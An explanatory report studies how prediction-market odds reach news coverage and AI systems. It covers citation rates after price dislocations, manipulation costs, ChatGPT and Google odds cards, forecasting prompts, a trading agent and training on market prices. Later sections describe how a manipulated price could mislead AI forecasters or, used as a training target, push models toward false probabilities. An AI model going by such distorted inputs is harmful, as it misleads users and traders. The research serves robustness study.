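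### 918 quotations and 44,976 price moves

To measure which of Polymarket's price moves end up in news articles, Ibrahim and Zaki linked the 173.7 million trades in their dataset to news from 2024 and 2025. They searched a global news database and found 6,990 English-language articles that mentioned prediction-market platforms. With the help of a language model, they identified 1,582 sentences that quoted market odds and tied 918 of them to a specific contract. Only 13 of the 918 were about Kalshi, so they left Kalshi out of the rest of the analysis.

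Two people independently checked 303 of the sentences the program had accepted, and agreed with it about 98% of the time on whether a sentence quoted odds. This is good evidence that the 918 quotations are mostly real, but it is little help in estimating how many the program missed.

The researchers counted a price move as a dislocation if it was at least five points and net buying or selling during it was in the top 10% for that market over the previous 30 days. They excluded the last 48 hours before settlement, when prices move toward 0% or 100% anyway. This left 44,976 dislocations in 9,590 markets. Because trading was compared with each market's own recent history, a few hundred dollars could qualify in a quiet market, while a few hundred thousand might not be enough in a busy one. These criteria can't distinguish manipulation from trading by insiders, gamblers or a crowd reacting to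 a court ruling.

### Comparing each market with itself

Ibrahim and Zaki compared weeks in which a market had a dislocation with ordinary weeks in the same market. Comparing markets that had a dislocation with markets that didn't would be misleading, because a presidential race attracts more trading and more coverage than a film award does. Only 951 markets had both kinds of week.

They also avoided simply counting articles, because every number about an election rises in election week. Instead, they took the articles in their collection that seemed to concern a market's question, and calculated the share that quoted its odds. Their main estimate, τ, is an average across markets, with more weight on those with more articles:

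τ = average of [ln(share after a dislocation) − ln(share in ordinary weeks)] = 0.283

The share of articles quoting a question's odds was about a third higher after a dislocation (e^0.283 ≈ 1.33). If 15% of the articles on a question quote its odds in an ordinary week, about 20% would do so in the three days after a dislocation. The researchers shuffled the labels on the weeks 1,000 times, within the same topic and calendar week, and almost never got a difference this large by chance (p = 0.001).

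The size of the increase depended on the subject. The share roughly doubled in sport, and rose by 46% in politics, 42% in finance and 8% in crypto. Culture and weather showed no clear change, and the estimate for technology was slightly negative. Ibrahim and Zaki looked for patterns in data from 2024 and tested them on data from 2025. The increases in sport, politics, finance and crypto passed that test, though crypto's was only 2% in 2025.

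These results don't show that the price moves caused the coverage, because the same event could cause both. Suppose a candidate does badly in a debate. Traders sell within minutes, and the next day's articles about the debate mention the odds. The data would show a dislocation followed by more citations even if no reporter had noticed the price move. Comparing a market with itself removes the effect of differences that stay constant, such as a race's general importance. The researchers also compared 242 markets with similar ones that had no dislocation in the same week, which removes the effect of general news about the topic. But neither comparison removes the effect of a debate that affects one contract more than similar ones.

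The order of events also doesn't show whether dislocations lead to citations. Of the 630 dislocations with a known date for the first citation, 74% came before that citation, and the overall increase was still 27% after excluding same-day citations. But articles about a debate also come after the trading, so we would expect the same order if the debate had prompted both.

Random bets like those Rasooly and Rozzi placed on Manifold could separate the two, but the experimenter would have to distort odds that newspapers print. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest less intrusive options, such as randomly varying what editors see, though that would need a newsroom's help.

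### Well-known markets get quoted

Only about 1.4% of dislocations were followed by a news citation of the market within seven days. Ibrahim and Zaki used 16,236 dislocations to estimate which features were associated with being quoted within three days. They had expected the size of the move to matter more than the cost of producing it.

| Feature of the market or move | Coefficient | Change in the odds of a citation for a typical (one standard deviation) increase |
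|---|---|---|
| Earlier trading volume | 0.610 | +84% |
| Cost of a five-point move | 0.301 | +35% |
| Size of the move | 0.159 | +17% |

Earlier trading volume, used as the measure of prominence, was by far the strongest predictor of news coverage. Reporters seem to quote markets they already know about, and even a big jump in an obscure contract seldom gets it quoted. The reason can't be determined from the numbers, but editors may choose important subjects, search engines may rank busy markets higher, or the platforms may promote them.

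Wash traders can inflate volume at almost no cost. If reporters choose markets by displayed volume, someone could make a contract look worth quoting without raising its real liquidity. The study doesn't test this, and public interest in an event could drive both volume and citations.

### What a quoted move costs

Ibrahim and Zaki's estimates of what it costs to move a price, introduced earlier, come from fitting this line to each contract's trading outside dislocations:

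change in price = α + λ × net dollars of buying

The slope, λ, is the price impact. If λ is 2.3 points per $10,000, a five-point rise corresponds to about $21,700 of net buying, close to the median of $21,773. No clear upward slope appeared in 57% of contracts, possibly because they had too few trades for an estimate, or so many waiting offers that ordinary buying didn't visibly move the price. The lack of a clear slope doesn't necessarily mean that moving these prices costs nothing or is impossible.

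The researchers then divided the median cost by the share of dislocations that were followed by a citation within seven days, and called the result "epistemic leverage". The table sorts dislocations into five equal groups by how often the contract had traded before.

| Group | Net trading for a five-point move | Cited within seven days | Cost divided by citation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least prominent fifth | $5,171 | 0.55% | $933,000 |
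| Second | $7,824 | 1.02% | $770,000 |
| Third | $16,573 | 1.66% | $997,000 |
| Fourth | $25,947 | 3.88% | $669,000 |
| Most prominent fifth | $56,927 | 6.93% | $822,000 |

In the least prominent fifth of markets, about one dislocation in 180 preceded a citation. At $5,171 each, 180 dislocations would cost roughly $0.9 million. In the most prominent fifth, the rate was one in 14, and 14 dislocations at $56,927 each would cost about $0.8 million. The totals are similar because the least prominent markets cost about one-eleventh as much to move, but reporters quote them only about a twelfth as often.

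Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that no group of markets is both cheap to move and widely quoted, so the few prominent markets deserve the most concern. They add that a campaign, an industry group or a government could easily afford the sums involved. The ratio is only roughly similar across groups, since the 95% range for the least prominent fifth runs from $535,000 to $2.38 million. It varies far more by topic: $5.58 million for sport, but only $455,000 for politics and $293,000 for culture.

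### Why the ratio is not a price list

A trader who spends $56,927 on contracts can resell them or wait for settlement. Suppose the right price is 50 cents and steady buying pushes the market price to 55. The average contract costs 52.5 cents and is worth 50, so the expected loss is just under 5% of the money spent, or about $2,700. Fourteen such purchases would lose about $39,000 on average, not $822,000. The same calculation for the least prominent fifth gives about $45,000. A manipulator would still need enough cash for each purchase, and would lose more if holding the price up required more buying.

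Other problems make the estimates too low. News often moves a price while people are buying, so each dollar of buying appears to move the price more than it does. Pushing the price without any news may therefore cost more than $56,927, and reporters may leave the move out if they can't find an explanation for it.

Many of the citations would have appeared without any price move. A manipulator may not mind, because a reporter who would have quoted 50% will now quote 55% if the price hasn't recovered. The citation rate counts any mention of the market's odds within a week, so some of the citations may quote a price that had already recovered.

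The cost estimates also leave out the smallest and largest markets. To get usable slopes, Ibrahim and Zaki kept only contracts with between 1,000 and 50,000 trades, so the "most prominent fifth" is the busiest fifth of the contracts in that range. The limits exclude the tiny local markets that worry Vincent and, almost certainly, the 2024 contracts on who would win the presidency, which newspapers quoted constantly.

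The data end in December 2025, and only two of the four deals, CNN's and CNBC's, began before then. Of the first citations that the researchers could classify, 613 came from outlets with no partnership and 17 from partner outlets, none of them Polymarket's own partners. A television ticker, a home-page panel or an AI product can show a price without a reporter choosing it. If a market is always on display, anyone who moves its price can expect the distortion to appear, so the cost per appearance is the cost of a single move. That cost is unknown for the odds shown on CNN, CNBC and Fox, because they come from Kalshi and the estimates are for Polymarket.

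### Laundered numbers

Rohanifar, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *Prediction Laundering*, compare the path from bet to headline with money laundering. They borrow the idea from the philosopher John MacFarlane, who described how someone unsure of a claim can pass it on without the doubt, so that the next person takes it as settled. The public can then end up trusting a claim that nobody in the chain was confident about.

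Rohanifar and colleagues describe four stages of a Polymarket market. Staff first decide which questions people can bet on, which favours events that are easy to measure. Trading then combines sincere forecasts, hedges and hunches into one price. The main page shows that price, but not whether one rich account set it. After settlement, only a Yes or No remains, even if people argued bitterly about the result. The researchers argue that when news outlets call the odds objective forecasts, the outlets lend their authority to numbers that mostly reflect a few people's money.

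The argument draws on four months of observing the platform and on sessions in which 27 people talked through what they saw in real markets. One participant said once she sees a number, "it stops feeling like an opinion", even though she knows it comes from a mess of guesses. Another said he would bet against his own candidate to make a loss less painful, and complained that other people would read his bet as a forecast.

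These remarks describe plausible ways to misread a price, but they can't show how common those misreadings are. The researchers recruited people through professional and academic networks and through other participants, and did not compare readers who had seen odds with readers who hadn't. Their point about hedging is also stronger for a single bet than for a price, because the bets roughly cancel out if supporters of both candidates hedge in equal amounts.

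Ibrahim and Zaki found that obscure markets seldom reach the news, which weakens one part of the laundering argument, the fear that someone could get a headline by trading to move the odds in such a market. Their results do not contradict the rest of the argument, because prominent markets also have large traders, and readers cannot see them from the displayed price.

### A channel for foreign influence

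In *Weaponizing the odds*, published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Wein (2026) warns that a hostile government could use the odds as propaganda. A single six-figure trade could shift a thin market on whether a regime will fall by a certain date. Networks of accounts and friendly media could then point to the price as neutral evidence that the regime is in trouble. War on the Rocks (2026) raises a similar concern about military crises, where states could move the odds on an attack to influence bargaining.

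Wein compares this to a film studio that spends part of its marketing budget on contracts predicting a successful opening weekend, then shows the price to entertainment reporters. The comparison points to a weakness in Ibrahim and Zaki's ratio. They measured how often reporters quote a market on average, but a manipulator can take the price to reporters himself or post it without them.

The influence campaigns Wein describes are hypothetical. He cites one real case, in which Israeli authorities indicted at least two people in February 2026 over bets based on classified intelligence. That case was about profiting from secrets, and the bets probably made the odds more accurate. Still, an influence campaign of the kind he describes needs no new technology and little money by government standards, and a modest one might never be discovered. Wein wants news outlets to set standards for citing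 odds, and platforms to disclose large or coordinated positions in markets on elections and security.

### The case for quoting odds

Supporters of quoting odds argue that readers want to know what is likely to happen and that odds give them a direct answer. Elisabeth Diana, Kalshi's head of communications, told AFP that people bet on what they think will happen, but tell pollsters what they want to happen. Enten similarly said on CNN that Kalshi's traders are "putting their money where their mouth is", according to TheWrap's *Inside Media’s Risky Bet on Explosive Prediction Markets*. Almar Latour, Dow Jones's chief executive, calls the odds a source of real-time insight into collective beliefs, to be read alongside traditional financial indicators.

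In *Rules of the Road for Newsrooms Grappling With Prediction Markets*, Tofel says he thinks the wisdom of crowds is useful for subjects including consumer confidence, turning polls into a chance of winning, and following results on election night. He writes that a newsroom that ignores such data "is missing a significant source". Michael Selig, the chair of the CFTC, goes further and says prediction markets can serve as a check on the news media.

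The record partly supports them. Vincent, who is critical of the partnerships, reports that the Iowa Electronic Markets beat the polls 74% of the time between 1988 and 2004. But Iowa limited each trader to $500, so its record is weaker evidence that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket are accurate. Refusing to quote odds can also make reporting worse, since a reporter who leaves out a fairly accurate price may rely instead on a pundit with a worse record and nothing at stake.

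In CJR's *A Bet Is Not a Poll* (2026), G. Elliott Morris, who used to run the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, calls it "incredibly irresponsible" to accept market prices as true probabilities. He objects partly to election probabilities in general, including those he used to publish, so a better market would not satisfy him. His former colleague Nathaniel Rakich says the odds are the conventional wisdom of "the type of people who put bets on elections". Dustin Gouker, who writes a newsletter on gambling, thinks journalists can use the odds, with caveats, to supplement other forecasts.

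About 70% of Kalshi's visitors come to check the odds and 30% come to trade. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, takes this as a sign that the data complement news and polls. The split does show demand for the odds, but it also means that most visitors do nothing to correct a wrong price, and that a manipulator can mislead more people than are there to trade against the manipulation.

### What readers do with a quoted price

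Ibrahim and Zaki did not measure whether quoted odds changed anyone's mind. The best experimental evidence comes from the laboratory observers described earlier. Distorted prices could mislead observers in one experiment, and observers in another distrusted prices that were accurate. They were watching markets to make a decision for money, whereas most people who see a ticker have no decision to make and may hardly notice it.

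Studies of election forecasts are better evidence about real readers. Vincent cites Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), who found that probabilities based on polls can confuse people about how certain a result is and discourage some from voting. Rakich describes the same confusion, saying that people see 70% and round it up to 100%. A market price looks just like such a forecast, so it may well have the same effect. But readers might trust a betting price less than a statistical model, or more because money is at stake, and the results for poll-based forecasts don't show which.

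The clearest real example of people misusing the odds comes from the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026. The markets had favoured Spencer Pratt, a Republican, to reach the general election. When he lost, right-wing influencers cited the odds as evidence of fraud, The Straits Times reports. A favourite's defeat is not evidence of fraud, since an event priced at 80% should fail to happen one time in five. Some of the misleading posts on X were labelled as paid partnerships, but the posts don't show how many readers believed them. Maryland's elections chief fears that lopsided odds could also keep voters at home, though he offered no evidence that they had.

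After the primary, Kalshi told its paid partners not to question the accuracy of official results and threatened to drop any who alleged without evidence that the election was rigged. These rules cover only paid partners, so anyone else can still post a screenshot of the odds.

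## How AI systems take in market odds

People who ask an AI system about the future may now get a prediction-market price or an answer influenced by one. Prices reach these systems in four ways. A company can display them on a card next to the chatbot's answer. A chatbot can find them in web pages and news articles. Developers of a forecasting system can include them in the prompt, the text a language model receives before it answers. Developers can also treat past prices as the correct answers when they train or test a model. A card repeats a false price exactly, while a model that receives the price may use it unchanged, adjust it or ignore it.

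### Cards in ChatGPT and Google

In July 2026, OpenAI began showing Kalshi's odds in ChatGPT for some World Cup football matches. A search for France against Spain showed a card giving France a 59% chance of reaching the final and Spain 41%. DeFi Rate's *OpenAI Begins Showing Kalshi World Cup Odds in ChatGPT Search Results* quotes OpenAI's help page, which describes the odds as informational and says users can't bet through ChatGPT. The companies have not disclosed whether either paid the other.

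The cards name Kalshi in a text label. The Next Web's *OpenAI is showing Kalshi’s World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* mentions an absence of "Kalshi branding", but it also describes a label reading "Source: Kalshi". DeFi Rate ran its own searches, some while logged out, and found that users could not click the label. Kalshi was also missing from the linked sources below the answer. A user who wants to know how much money is behind the 59% therefore has to find the market on their own.

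The figures on the cards differed from Kalshi's own by about one percentage point in both semifinals, which suggests that the cards don't update continuously. A card that copies the price every few minutes could miss a brief distortion, or it could copy the distorted price and keep showing it after the market had recovered.

The feature produced odds for searches about specific matches or match days, but not for "World Cup winner" or for particular baseball and American football games. OpenAI's description covers only the World Cup, which ended in July.

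Google's use of market odds is broader. On 5 November 2025, it announced that people could ask Google Finance about future events and see current probabilities from Kalshi and Polymarket, along with how they had changed. Ajibade reported in *Google Integrates Polymarket, Kalshi Prediction Market Data into Search Results* that the rollout would start with users of Google's experimental Labs programme and then expand. By July 2026, The Next Web reported that the odds appeared in Google's search results and Google Finance.

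World Cup semifinals attract a lot of trading, so moving their odds probably takes a lot of money. Google's example question was about US economic growth in 2025, and markets on economic indicators are often much smaller. A card shows both kinds of price the same way. Small errors also matter more when the odds are close. Smart and colleagues note that people who skim headlines may learn only who is likely to win from a price. ChatGPT's card for the other semifinal gave England 55% and Argentina 45%, so a six-point error would have made the wrong team look like the favourite.

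### Odds found by searching

A chatbot that searches the web reads whatever text the search returns, and some of that text quotes odds. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), an Oxford thesis, gives a rough idea of how often. Levy used Perplexity's AI search tools to write two summaries of current information for each of 512 busy Polymarket questions. According to a note Levy added in October 2026, eight of the 1,024 summaries contained the current market price or a figure close to it, and another ten contained old prices that differed substantially from the current ones.

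These 18 cases make up less than 2% of the summaries, but the prompts asked for background information, and half of the prompts told the search tool not to forecast. Someone who asks a chatbot who will win an election may see market odds more often.

Trading can't correct an old price that an article has already quoted. Suppose a large purchase raises a contract from 50% to 60% for an hour, and a reporter quotes the higher figure. Other traders may undo the whole distortion by evening, but a chatbot that finds the article a week later can still repeat 60%. If several articles quote the same price, they may also look like separate sources that agree.

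Search tools could reduce this problem by flagging quoted odds and replacing them with current ones. A language model could do the flagging, as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did in the news study by Ibrahim and Zaki.

News that doesn't quote a price can also push models and traders in the same wrong direction. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) examined Polymarket contracts on whether Russia would capture territory and found that prices were on average 3.5 points too high, judged by the outcomes. English-language news raised one model's estimates by 2.4 points and another's by 1.4. If traders had read similar news, a model's agreement with the market would be weak evidence that the price was right. However, only three of the 65 contracts settled Yes, so the size of the market's error is uncertain.

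### Odds in a forecasting prompt

Builders of forecasting systems often give the model a market price because prices are usually informative. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) calls the price the most powerful single input for questions that have a market. Other builders leave it out. *TimeSeek* (2026) withheld prices from ten models to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a recently seen number.

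Models that see the market price tend to make forecasts close to it. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did. GPT-5's and Grok 4's forecasts were closer to the price than those of Llama 4 Scout, which avoided extreme forecasts even when the market was almost certain. The price may not have caused the agreement, since a model could have reached a similar estimate from the news.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the market price directly. The system, built at the hedge fund Bridgewater, runs several copies of a language model that search the news separately, then reconciles their forecasts. The researchers ran it on questions from public prediction markets, with and without search and with and without the market price. They blocked the largest prediction-market sites from the search so that the system could not look up the price.

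They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| What the forecast used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Neither search nor price | 0.116 |
| Price, no search | 0.103 |
| Price alone, without a language model | 0.096 |
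| Search, no price | 0.085 |
| Search and price | 0.075 |

The model's forecasts were less accurate than the price it was given when it could not search, but more accurate when it could. This is encouraging, because a system that gathers its own evidence has something to compare with a false price. But the subset contained only 76 questions. The researchers also estimated that about 1.65% of search results revealed information from after the forecast date, which could have inflated the scores with search. Blocking betting sites also does not block news articles that quote the odds, so the model may sometimes have seen a price when it was not supposed to.

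A harder test used 1,610 questions drawn from 322 markets, each with at least 5,000 contracts traded. The markets scored 0.111 and the system 0.126, but a combination of the two did better than either alone. A designer who cares only about average accuracy therefore has good reason to include the market price.

### Asking the model to evaluate the price

The wording of the prompt matters too. In *Forecasting Future Language*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied 856 Kalshi contracts on whether a company would use a particular word in its next earnings call, where managers discuss results with investors. A week before each call, they gave GPT-5.1 recent news, the transcript of the company's previous call, or both. They added the market price as a plain fact in one version of the prompt, and in another they told the model to treat the price as a starting estimate and revise it based on the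 evidence.

They also measured calibration, which is whether events given a 70% chance, for example, happen about 70% of the time. They sorted the forecasts into ten bands, and the calibration gap is the average difference between the forecasts in a band and how often those events happened.

| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 without news, transcript or price | 0.264 | 19.9 |
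| With news and transcript | 0.199 | 9.3 |
| Also with the price, as a plain fact | 0.167 | 7.1 |
| Also told to evaluate the price | 0.147 | 5.1 |
| Market price alone | 0.140 | 6.5 |
| 70% market price, 30% evaluated forecast | 0.139 | 6.7 |

Asking the model to evaluate the price made its forecasts better calibrated than the market's, although their Brier score was still slightly worse. The model's forecast and the market price were on opposite sides of 50% in only 70 cases, and the price was closer to the outcome in 42 of them. The model did best when the price was close to 50%. Its forecast was closer in 17 of the 30 disagreements where the price was between 50% and 60%, but in only one of the 14 where the price was above 70%.

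The study doesn't show that telling a model to question the market price protects the model from manipulation. The instruction also tells the model to start from that price, so the forecasts may have improved because the model deferred to the market more. That deference would improve forecasts when the price is accurate but worsen them when it has been manipulated.

The blended forecast in the last row is certain to pass on most of a false price, because the price makes up 70% of the blend. If someone raises a contract from 50% to 60%, the forecast rises by seven points even if the language model's estimate doesn't change, and by ten if that estimate rises as much as the price. The blend's Brier score is only 0.001 better than the market's, so in a market that someone might want to distort, the blend offers little extra accuracy and almost no protection against manipulation.

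### An agent that bets against the price

A trading agent has a reason to find mistakes in the price, because it can profit from them. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a search tool and $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. (Both this study and the one on earnings calls have a co-author from Kalshi.) Every two hours, the program showed the model each eligible contract's rules and market data and asked for a probability. It then bought Yes or No in an amount that grew with the gap between the model's probability, p, and the price, q:

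size of bet ∝ p − q

The agent turned $200 into $360.67 in a month, a gain of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%, so a few trades produced much of the gain. The result shows that an AI agent can trade profitably after fees, but the trial was too short and too small to predict how an agent would do with much more money.

Some of its forecasts differed sharply from the market price. One contract was on whether President Trump would sign any executive orders between 19 and 25 April. The model's estimate at first matched the market price of about 77%. On 22 April it found that a recent order in the news dated from 18 April, one day too early to count, and it cut its estimate to 31%. Yes still cost 66 cents, so the agent bought No. The president signed no orders that week.

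In another case, from the researchers' archive of AI forecasts, the market put the chance of more than two inches of rain in Dallas in January 2026 at 98%. Gemini 3 discounted that price because its weather data showed only 0.48 inches by 23 January, and because the market gave more than three inches a higher chance than more than two, which cannot be right. It answered 22%, and the month's total was below two inches.

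These examples show that a model can reject a bad price when it has specific evidence against it. But the researchers chose them as illustrations, and when a model disagreed sharply with the market, the market was usually right. For Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 as a group, when the forecast differed from the price by 70 to 90 points, the model's side won only 10.5% of the time. Forecasts that far from the price imply at least 70% confidence, so they should have been right much more often. A model trained or instructed to give prices less weight would therefore make more mistakes in ordinary markets, and nobody has shown that it could limit this adjustment to manipulated ones.

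The agent's trading rules could also cause it to miss small distortions. After trading a contract, it did not look at that contract again until the price had moved by at least 10 cents, so a manipulator who raised the price by 5 cents might not trigger a new forecast.

### The missing experiment

None of these tests changes the price while keeping everything else the same. Alur and colleagues compared having a price with not having one, and Kim and colleagues compared two ways of presenting it, but both used real prices. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives language models altered odds and measures how much their answers change.

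Studies of other errors can't show how models respond to manipulated odds. Levy reports that all the models trained for the thesis could be misled by false information in the summaries they received. In one example, a summary wrongly implied that Israel or Iran had broken their ceasefire in a way that settled a Polymarket contract as Yes. The model answered 100%, when the market price was 0.6%. A false report of missile strikes is direct evidence about the event, whereas a price is a number without an explanation, so a model might trust a manipulated price much more or much less than it trusted the report. The mistake also came from the model that wrote the summary, not from someone who had planted false text.

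Research on anchoring suggests how to run the missing test. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) shows models a high or a low number before asking a factual question, and calculates

anchoring = [ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

A score of 0 means the number had no effect on the estimate, and a score of 1 means the estimate moved as much as the number did. To test odds, researchers could give a model the same news twice, once with a market price of 45% and once with 55%. If it answered 48% and 52%, its score would be about 0.4. The study also compares numbers presented as informative with numbers presented as irrelevant. Researchers could do the same with odds by describing the price as coming from either a busy market or one with three traders. A sensible model should give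 the busy market's price more weight.

### Prices as the right answer

Levy trained models on market prices, on the assumption that they approximate the true probability of an event. The alternative is to train on outcomes, which are noisy. For example, a model that gives a fair die a one-in-six chance of landing on six is right. But if the die lands on another number, training penalizes the model for giving six any chance, and if it lands on six, training rewards the model less than one that was certain of a six.

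The training method has a model write 16 answers to each question, scores them, and makes the better-scoring kinds of answer more likely in future. If the market price is q and the model answers p, the score is

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

which is highest when p equals q. Suppose the true chance of an event is 50%, but a manipulator has pushed the price to 60%. A model that answers 60% scores −0.673, while one that correctly answers 50% scores −0.693. Training would then push the model towards the false price.

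One bad price among Levy's 512 questions would probably do little harm, because the model is learning a general skill. A bias shared by many prices would be more serious. Levy chose the questions with the highest trading volume, but that does not protect against this, because wash traders have hugely inflated the volume of some Polymarket contracts.

After training, models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) averaged scores of −0.31 to −0.42, against −0.62 for the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the test used the same formula and further market prices, so the higher scores show only that the small models had learned to match Polymarket better than Claude did. They may not have been better at predicting events, because a model that copied the market's mistakes would also have scored well.

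The case for training on prices rather than outcomes also rests partly on a simulation. Levy took arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and trained a model either on the answers or on random yes-or-no results, using the answers as percentage probabilities. The model got about 75% of problems right when trained on the answers and 65% when trained on the random results. According to an added note, a flaw in the training method, which later research identified, weakens the outcome-based results. Training on outcomes may therefore be more practical than the thesis suggests.

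Other research also uses market prices to evaluate AI models. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares models with the last price on Manifold before their training data ends. If nobody had bet by then, it uses the market creator's opening figure, which is 50% by default, so the "market" forecast may involve no trading. *StakeBench* (2026) asks models to predict from traders' comments whether a price will rise or fall next. A model that predicted a rise would get credit even if a manipulator caused it.

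*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) is too confident, at least about small markets, when it says that markets are robust against manipulation because anyone can profit by betting against a wrong price. Rasooly and Rozzi caused long-lasting price distortions on Manifold.

Researchers can avoid the problem by scoring forecasts against what happened. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 settled Polymarket questions without prices and compared their answers with the results. A manipulated price can't affect such a test, but a wrong settlement can. Disputes like the one over the Ukrainian minerals deal suggest that the researchers trust settlements too much when they say the process filters out ambiguous questions.

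### When traders ask the AI

A feedback loop could develop if traders relied on AI systems that defer to the market. This is an inference, because none of these studies measures how many traders use such systems or what they do with the answers. Suppose a trader's AI assistant gives the price a weight of w and its own research, r, the remaining weight. The gap between its forecast and the price q is then

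(1 − w)(r − q)

If research points to 50% but a manipulator has raised the price to 60%, a trader who relied on the research alone would think the price was ten points too high. An assistant that gave the price 70% of the weight, as in the best blend for earnings calls, would answer 57%, which makes the price look only three points too high. Traders who relied on that answer and bet in proportion to the gap would stake 30% as much against the false price, and they would not bet at all if fees and the spread came to three cents.

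Each trader might be right to use such an assistant, because the blend is more accurate on average. But the more traders defer to the price, the less their trades correct a false one, as in the simulations described earlier.

Asking several AI systems may not restore the lost independence, because chatbots that have read the same news and seen the same price are not equivalent to independent traders. Li and colleagues found that their models tended to make large errors on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.62 for events after the models' training data ended. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising result leads to large errors for every forecaster.

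AI could also make markets harder to manipulate. It lowers the cost of research, so a hobbyist can check a weather record or a contract's fine print that nobody would have paid an analyst to read. In Gu and colleagues' archive of 94,453 forecasts, five of 18 combinations of model and prompt were significantly more accurate than the market. If most traders deferred to the price, the few who used such systems for independent research would find more mistakes to profit from. Hanson and Oprea rely on the same incentive, and it has the same limits here.

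## How much weight a market price deserves as evidence

If worries about manipulation led newsrooms to stop quoting odds and AI companies to keep them out of their systems' answers, readers would lose whatever the prices add to polls, statistical models and expert forecasts. The size of that loss depends on the subject and on how soon the event will happen.

### What readers lose without the odds

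*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* compares the two main exchanges with poll-based models over the last month of the 2024 US campaign, using average daily Brier scores (lower is better).

| Contests | Money on Kalshi | Kalshi | Polymarket | FiveThirtyEight | The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 state and district presidential contests | $47.5 million | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.053 | 0.046 |
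| 19 Senate races | $10.1 million | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.094 | 0.108 |
| 24 House districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.229 (16 districts) | 0.192 | |

The markets beat the models on the presidency, roughly tied with FiveThirtyEight on the Senate and lost to it on the House. The House loss might be due to how little money was behind those contracts, but they traded for only six days, which the researchers warn is too short to tell the effect of a thin market from a bad week. The presidential result is also weaker evidence than 56 contests would suggest, because polling errors tend to affect many states at once.

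Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, studied more than 2,500 markets on four exchanges over the campaign's last five weeks. Their accuracy figures describe prices on the eve of the election, according to a later version of the paper. By then, 93% of PredictIt's markets pointed to the right outcome, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. Much of the difference arose because Kalshi and especially Polymarket listed many contracts on things traders predicted badly, such as a candidate's exact winning margin or the words in a speech. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports that Kalshi and Polymarket did not differ significantly once Clinton and Huang allowed for the type of question, though PredictIt was still ahead.

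PredictIt did best in this study, but it had the worst Brier score of any market for the national race. The two measures differ because PredictIt's 53% for Trump and Polymarket's 60% both pointed to the right winner, but the Brier score is better for a market that gave the winner a higher chance. With only one national result, the Brier ranking mostly shows which markets gave Trump a better chance.

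The evidence from the 2026 midterms is less favorable to the markets. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* analysis that found the markets no better than election forecasts for most of the race, but better near Election Day, when polls and forecasts had become stale. *Prediction markets vs. polls* (Williams, 2026) likewise reports that the markets beat late polls at identifying the winners of several key races.

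Expert forecasters may have done slightly better than the markets even just before the vote. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026) compared Polymarket's prices on the day before the vote with the forecasts of Good Judgment's "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. Over 16 races, the superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101 (lower is better), assuming the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. However, Good Judgment was evaluating its own forecasts, and the two disagreed about the favourite in only one race, Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%.

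So a reader with a good election model loses little by ignoring the odds in July and somewhat more in the last week. The same seems to be true of economic data. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper in which Kalshi's forecasts of inflation and unemployment were about as accurate as the Bloomberg survey of economists. Ignoring the odds probably loses the most information where nobody publishes another forecast, as with many questions about wars or court rulings. An AI system can't easily replace the odds from memory. When Li and colleagues gave four Claude models only the text of Polymarket questions, the models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while predicting the average rate of Yes outcomes for every question would have scored about 0.216.

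### Does 70 cents mean 70%?

Even an honest price can need correcting. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to check how often contracts at each price paid out. The relationship has the form

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p))

where p is the price and P is the estimated chance. If a is 0 and b is 1, the price can be read directly as a probability. For political contracts on Kalshi about a week before settlement, b was 1.83. Leaving a aside, a price of 70 cents then corresponds to a chance of about 83%. Weather prices erred in the other direction in the last two days, when they were too extreme.

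This would make a typical political price too cautious, and the error would be larger than many of the distortions manipulators have achieved. *Makers and Takers* similarly finds that cheap contracts on Kalshi are overpriced. But a newsroom shouldn't print 83% when the market shows 70%, because Le estimates that about half of the variation in b across subjects, trade sizes and time horizons is noise. The pattern also doesn't appear everywhere. In *Kalshi Turns Election Markets Into New Midterm Forecasting Hub*, Breen cites a *Washington Post* check of hundreds of 2026 primaries, in which candidates priced between 70% and 80% won 75% of the time.

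Single upsets are much weaker evidence about calibration. In August 2026 Francesca Hong lost the Wisconsin primary for governor after Kalshi's market had given her a 95% chance of winning. Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara replied that "5% is not 0%", according to Fortune (2026). Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes *The Wall Street Journal* on further surprises in Brazil and Serbia, but such a list omits the favourites who won.

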